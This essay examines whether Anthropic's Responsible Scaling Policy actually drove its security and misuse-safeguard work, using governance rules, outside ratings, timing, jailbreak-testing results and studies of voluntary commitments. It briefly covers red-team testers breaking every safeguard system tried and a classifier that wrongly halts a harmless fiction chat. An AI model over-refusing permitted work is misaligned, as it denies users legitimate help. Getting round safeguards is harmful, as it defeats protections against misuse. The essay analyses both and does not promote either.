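Anthropic must get a full outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its AI research threshold, and the redactions are so extensive that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide that the redactions go that far.

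It is an open question whether the first condition is met, because Anthropic's November statement to regulators was based on models the company expected to build. If the next Risk Report covers only weaker models, Anthropic could argue that the rule does not apply yet. The second condition is also a matter of judgement, because a reader may be unable to assess the security controls but still able to assess the report as a whole.

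The Trust can ask for a review whether or not those conditions hold. It had not done so for the August report, and Zvi Mowshowitz thought it should at least do so next time. On paper, the Trust has considerable power over the company. Anthropic told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the Trust generally elects and removes the directors who will make up a majority of the board. But the seven co-founders will jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thought the Trust looked well suited to governing a company but not built to oversee AI safety.

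Employees can see the most. The policy guarantees that at least 200 of them will see the whole report, which makes it harder for Anthropic to misdescribe its safeguards without someone noticing. Anthropic promises to protect people who report breaches, and if a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it. It also promises that no agreement with current or former employees will stop them from raising safety concerns in public. It does not promise to publish the reports of breaches it receives. It *may* give public notice of a serious breach, so a long period without any notice could mean that nobody complained or that the complaints were kept internal.

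For the August report, Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents, messages and code, and asked it to check the draft for omissions. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes. The model judged the section it reviewed largely faithful, but objected that one part was more reassuring than the full record supported, and that Anthropic had entirely redacted an incident it could have described in general terms. The model also disclosed that senior staff had argued both for and against raising the risk rating.

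Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. Otherwise, outsiders would not have known about the disagreement or how important the missing incident was. But the reviewer was a model that Anthropic trained, checking Anthropic's account of the risks from its own models, a conflict of interest the model itself pointed out. Its criticisms are more credible than its praise because Anthropic had no reason to invent them.

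### Ratings by outside organisations

Some organisations use public information to score AI developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of outside experts to grade companies using published documents and the companies' answers to a survey. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well developers identify, measure and reduce risks. METR's comparison of frameworks records what the policies have in common but does not rank them.

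A company's rank depends partly on how its rivals do. Meta rose two places in the institute's summer 2026 index, which could happen without any change in its own protections if two rivals got worse. An overall grade also combines security with other areas. If security were one of six equally weighted areas, going from zero to full marks on it would raise a company's overall score by only a sixth of the maximum.

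Such ratings are least informative about weight security, because companies have good reasons to keep the details secret. If two developers had identical controls but only one published a list of them, a rater could give credit only to that one. Disclosure can also lower a company's rating when it reveals a failure, such as the gap Anthropic reported in its bioweapon classifiers. A rater who marked Anthropic down for this would be rewarding any rival that had the same gap but had nothing to report because it never looked.

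Raters could reduce this problem by asking every developer whether, when, and how it had searched for the same gap. Anthropic said it published its failures partly so other developers would check for them.

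## Would the work have been done without the framework?

Even a complete list of Anthropic's safeguards would not show which ones the company would have built without the RSP, because no version of Anthropic without the policy exists for comparison. The next best approach is to identify what else pushed Anthropic towards the same work, and to ask whether the policy or those other pressures better explain the record.

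### Other reasons to do the work

Anthropic had a reason to guard its model weights before it had a policy, because each new model makes the weights more valuable to thieves. That could explain its security work. The share of its staff working on security fell, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the team itself probably grew. The value of the weights can't explain the classifiers, which don't prevent theft.

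Business customers want suppliers to protect their data, and that demand probably explains much of the work behind Anthropic's four certifications. They have less reason to care whether Claude's weights leak or whether Claude helps a stranger with a pathogen. Some customers in the life sciences would prefer weaker classifiers.

Laws came too late to explain the first ASL-3 release, since neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice existed when Anthropic began the work in 2023. They matter more now. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers edit their frameworks, found that Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its RSP moved the commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document. Governments can also act without a framework law. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 suspended on national security grounds within days of its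 June 2026 release, according to the Future of Life Institute.

The strongest rival explanation is that Anthropic's staff and leaders already cared about these dangers. The company gave up a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The RSP has no threshold for either, so Anthropic accepted a commercial loss on principle without its framework requiring it. But concern among some staff doesn't explain why people who thought the danger exaggerated also did the work. Karnofsky also says that policies like the RSP get most of their effect from employees who take them seriously. If he is right, the concern and the policy worked together, and it makes little sense to credit only one of them.

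Anthropic activated its safeguards before its competitors did, so it can't have copied theirs. Imitation is a better explanation for the work at OpenAI, which followed in July 2025, and Google DeepMind, which followed in August.

The stock market listing cannot explain ASL-3 either, because Anthropic activated it 17 months before filing to sell shares. The listing may have influenced more recent decisions. A week before the filing, Anthropic reported that it had completed several Roadmap goals, and five weeks after the filing it announced the delay to its next model. But some of those goals had fallen due around the start of October, so readers would have expected an update then anyway. General concern for reputation is harder to treat as a rival explanation, because the policy is supposed to work partly through fear of embarrassment.

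### Timing

By May 2024, Anthropic was building classifiers and a two-person approval system for access to its model weights, a year before it had a model for which it could not rule out dangerous capabilities. That timing is better explained by its framework commitments than by a reaction to its own test results. But Anthropic's revenue and the value of its weights were also growing over that period, which could also explain the work.

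In July 2023, two months before the RSP, Anthropic and six other companies had already made security promises to the White House. They said they would limit access to model weights to staff who needed it and set up programmes to detect insider threats. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, searched public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence that companies had done so. The researchers found evidence of Anthropic's insider programme but not of the limits on access. In May 2025, Anthropic described two-person approval in its ASL-3 report.

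A promise with no deadline had produced nothing that outsiders could see in 17 months, and the control became visible when a launch depended on it. This is decent evidence that the RSP made a difference, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for what companies had published, so Anthropic may already have been limiting access for some time without saying so.

Anthropic's preparations were also concentrated in the three months before the release of Opus 4. A company that only wanted to protect a valuable asset would have had less reason to finish in that quarter, but any product launch creates a deadline, even without a safety framework.

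In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to hold models back. If that commitment had driven the security and safeguard work, the work should have slowed. It doesn't seem to have. Staff met the jailbreak-finding goal almost three months early, and Anthropic later added to its security goals. But by then its models had broken into real websites, new laws applied to it, and it was preparing to sell shares. These pressures could have kept the work going, so its continuation is only weak evidence that the commitment had not mattered.

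### Specificity

If a framework directed the work, safeguards should have advanced more in the areas it names than in those it leaves out. In May 2025, Anthropic aimed its strongest classifiers at misuse involving biological weapons, the area where its policy required action.

The pattern extends to other developers. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading model as in another released six months earlier. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that safeguards improved only for certain models and kinds of request, and that the testers broke every system they tried. A speaker in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* credited these gains to targeted investment by companies and said that biology was better defended than other topics.

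The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 grades allow a rough version of the same test across nine companies. Its reviewers graded risk assessment, which includes the tests for dangerous abilities that frameworks call for. They based those grades on what companies had done, not what they had promised. They also graded current harms, a category that includes user privacy and watermarking, which safety frameworks mostly leave out.

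| Company | Published framework | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C+ | C |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | D- |
| xAI | Yes | D- | F |
| Z.ai | No | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | F | C- |
| DeepSeek | No | F | D- |
| Mistral | No | F | F |

All five companies with frameworks did better on risk assessment than all four without. On current harms, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no frameworks, did better than Meta and xAI, which do. The advantage is clearest on risk assessment, the subject that frameworks cover, as we would expect if frameworks have an effect. But risk assessment involves testing a model, which is only the step before protecting it. The five companies with frameworks are also all American-owned, and the other four are Chinese or French, so they face different laws, customers and local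 expectations.

The policy predicts which problems Anthropic worked on better than it predicts which methods the company used. Anthropic's October 2024 plan left out the limits on outgoing data and included the slower monitoring that later became a low priority.

Anthropic will build safeguards against a danger that its framework doesn't cover, at least when the danger is obvious. The clearest example is hacking, for which the RSP has no threshold. Anthropic thought Claude Mythos too dangerous to release without tight restrictions after the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major browsers and operating systems. The danger from biological weapons was less obvious, because even a long laboratory trial could not show whether Claude helped novices. A rule that puts the burden of proof on the company should make the most difference in such a case, since without one the company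 could easily wait for better evidence.

Better data would not remove one weakness of this test, which is that developers write frameworks about the dangers that already worry them. Under the White House pledge of July 2023, for example, companies were to test whether their models made biological weapons easier to develop, so Anthropic was committed to looking at the subject before it wrote the RSP.

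### Comparison

Stein-Perlman pointed out in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (August 2025) that within three months Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all begun to say that their best models might have dangerous biological abilities. All four said that they relied on classifiers to block harmful answers. Their frameworks differed a great deal in age and detail, and xAI did not complete its framework until that August. If such different frameworks came with similar safeguards at almost the same time, the frameworks may not have been the main cause. Other possible causes are that the models had reached similar abilities and that each company could see what the others were doing.

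But the four companies did not act independently. Anthropic had published its classifier method months before the others' launches, and the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped fund the laboratory trial, has published a guide to safeguards against biological misuse based partly on discussions with its own experts. If the RSP caused Anthropic to develop classifiers and the others then copied the idea, a comparison between the companies would show no difference, even though the policy was the original cause.

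Imitation is less of a problem for weight security, because companies keep most of that work secret. Wang and colleagues scored companies yes or no on whether they had described three things: cybersecurity practices for weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on access. Their cut-off was the end of 2024, just before Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published frameworks.

| Company | First framework | Weight security score, end of 2024 |
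|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 67% |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 67% |
| Google | May 2024 | 33% |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | 67% |
| Amazon | February 2025 | 33% |
| Meta | February 2025 | 0% |

The three companies with frameworks averaged 56%, and the three without averaged 33%. This fits the forcing-function account, but with three questions and six companies, the gap amounts to two extra yes answers. Microsoft had no framework and did as well as Anthropic, but it is an old company that sells software to governments, so it had many other reasons to be good at security. Meta was giving away the weights of its main models at the time, so it had less to protect.

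Stein-Perlman thought the safeguards against misuse through companies' own products might be adequate, but saw no serious planning to prevent theft of the model weights. Most of these companies' frameworks covered both. The difference may be because a classifier uses only a few per cent of a company's computing and outsiders can test it by attacking it, while strong weight security slows every researcher down and outsiders can't tell whether it works. Frameworks seem to have prompted more work where it was easy to do and outsiders could check it, which is also where companies would be most likely to act without a framework.

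### Cost

A company that keeps a safeguard its customers dislike must have a reason other than pleasing them. The classifiers are an example, because ordinary users run into them. In a reply to Stein-Perlman, one user described asking Claude Opus how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. Claude stopped partway through a sentence that mentioned "biological monitoring", and the chat shut down. The user guessed that the story's genetically engineered characters had set off the classifier.

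Anthropic has kept the classifiers for a year and a half despite incidents like this and complaints from biologists. According to Karnofsky, staff who wanted to loosen them had to consider how they would explain the change publicly. This is good evidence that the policy helped preserve the classifiers, even if it did not create them.

The classifiers are a small burden, though. They refuse roughly one request in 2,000, and an attack traced to Claude would hurt the company far more than those refusals do. An insurer might have required the same safeguards without a framework. Companies weakened their frameworks when the commitments were more demanding. Shortly before a launch, Anthropic changed its security standard so that it no longer covered the threat from employees with access to the weights. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all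 weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

### How much the insiders' word is worth

The most direct testimony on the causal question comes from Karnofsky, who claims that Anthropic would not have reached its present resistance to jailbreaks without something like the RSP. He helped design this kind of policy and is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president, so he would find it hard to conclude that such policies had made no difference.

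Suppose someone in his position would credit the policy 95% of the time if it had worked and 60% of the time if it had not. An outsider who started at even odds should then be about 61% confident that it worked. Testimony like this is useful but can't settle whether the policy worked.

His admissions of failure make him more believable. He reports that staff misunderstood the security standard, that the focus on weights may have displaced better work, and that preparation for ASL-4 went badly. Someone who only wanted to advertise the policy would have left these out. But they are weaker evidence of candor than they seem, because he was arguing in February 2026 for replacing the old policy, and its faults helped his case. His doubt about whether jailbreak resistance deserved so much effort is stronger evidence, since it weakens his own best example.

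He also did not see the work begin, because he started advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted the RSP, when staff had already been working on ASL-3 for months. The note in Sharma and colleagues' classifier paper is better evidence of the reasons for that early work.

Critics who say that the policy never bound Anthropic have a strong case, since the company could always rewrite it. Greenblatt thought in 2025 that the policy's vaguer tests depended on what Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan considered reasonable, and that if Anthropic could not meet one, its leaders would do what they thought best. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, makes the same point about developers in general, and notes that no outside body could demand a justification when Anthropic changed its policy in May 2025. It also accepts that several developers have delayed or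 restricted releases after their own tests.

But a policy that doesn't bind the people at the top can still change what staff do, as long as staff believe it is binding. The critics' accounts suggest that some employees believed this. Habryka complains that employees presented the RSP to him as a firm commitment, and Greenblatt did not think they saw it as a publicity exercise. Neither had any wish to flatter the company. Employees who discuss the policy with its critics are probably not typical, though, and the engineers who had to fit classifiers into production systems may have cared much less.

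Former employees can also provide evidence, since they no longer answer to the company. Steven Adler, one of the commentators who rejected OpenAI's reading of its own framework, worked on safety there until 2024. He left before the company wrote the disputed rule, so his reading of it is well informed, but he can't say firsthand how staff understood it.

### Do AI companies keep their voluntary commitments?

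A framework can hardly force any work if companies routinely ignore it, so it matters whether they keep such promises. Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and applied them to 16 companies. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-question pairs, agreed on about three-quarters of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, Anthropic scored 80%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored 13%.

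Weight security scored lowest of the eight. The paper gives its average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, and the difference is entirely due to whether Palantir, a data analysis company, gets zero or full marks. Both figures are low, but companies have a legitimate reason to publish little about their security.

Keeping a commitment does not show that the commitment changed what a company did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, as they had promised, but companies that sell models would have done that anyway. The seven companies that signed first scored an average of 69% for keeping their commitments, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, companies signed because of what they were already doing, and signing explains little of their behavior.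 Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did about each commitment, partly to show whether they acted differently because of it.

Twenty companies signed commitments linked to the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, including a relatively easy one, to publish a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories it examined. METR's December 2025 list includes the other twelve.

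It is harder to say whether those twelve follow their published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and concluded that many commitments were too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that combined its peers' best practices would score 54%, three times the median, so most could promise much more without inventing new practices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found few outside checks on whether developers comply and called the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain.

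A company can also comply with its framework by weakening the commitments in it. Zhu compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, tracing 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Where the company had published an account of the revision, someone reading only that account could not have identified 64% of the changes. Weakened commitments were harder to spot than strengthened ones.

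Zhu used Claude models for the first round of coding and checked disputed cases himself, with no second human coder. The line between partly and fully announced changes was especially hard to draw. If partly announced changes count as announced, the share of hidden changes falls from 64% to 30%. The results on the direction of the changes were more consistent when other models repeated the coding.

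Zhu traced the two largest revisions of Anthropic's policy in full. In October 2024 the company weakened, removed or moved 47 commitments, strengthened 10 and added 22, yet seven months later it still activated ASL-3 protections. These counts don't distinguish trivial edits from major retreats, but they suggest that staff were not working through the policy line by line. The revision kept the policy's central promise, to have stronger protections in place before releasing a more dangerous model, and staff may have been working towards that. They may equally have been doing what they would have done without a policy.

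The newest pledge will make the question harder to answer. On 29 September 2026, the US president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord that asks each company for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses an economic model of the race between developers and finds that audits that make safety research more productive also make companies race faster, which cancels 26 to 34% of the gain in safety. The auditors may at least produce records of what each company does. But the five AI developers that signed already had their own frameworks, so a researcher who finds that their safeguards have improved since the signing will also have to rule out the accord as the cause.
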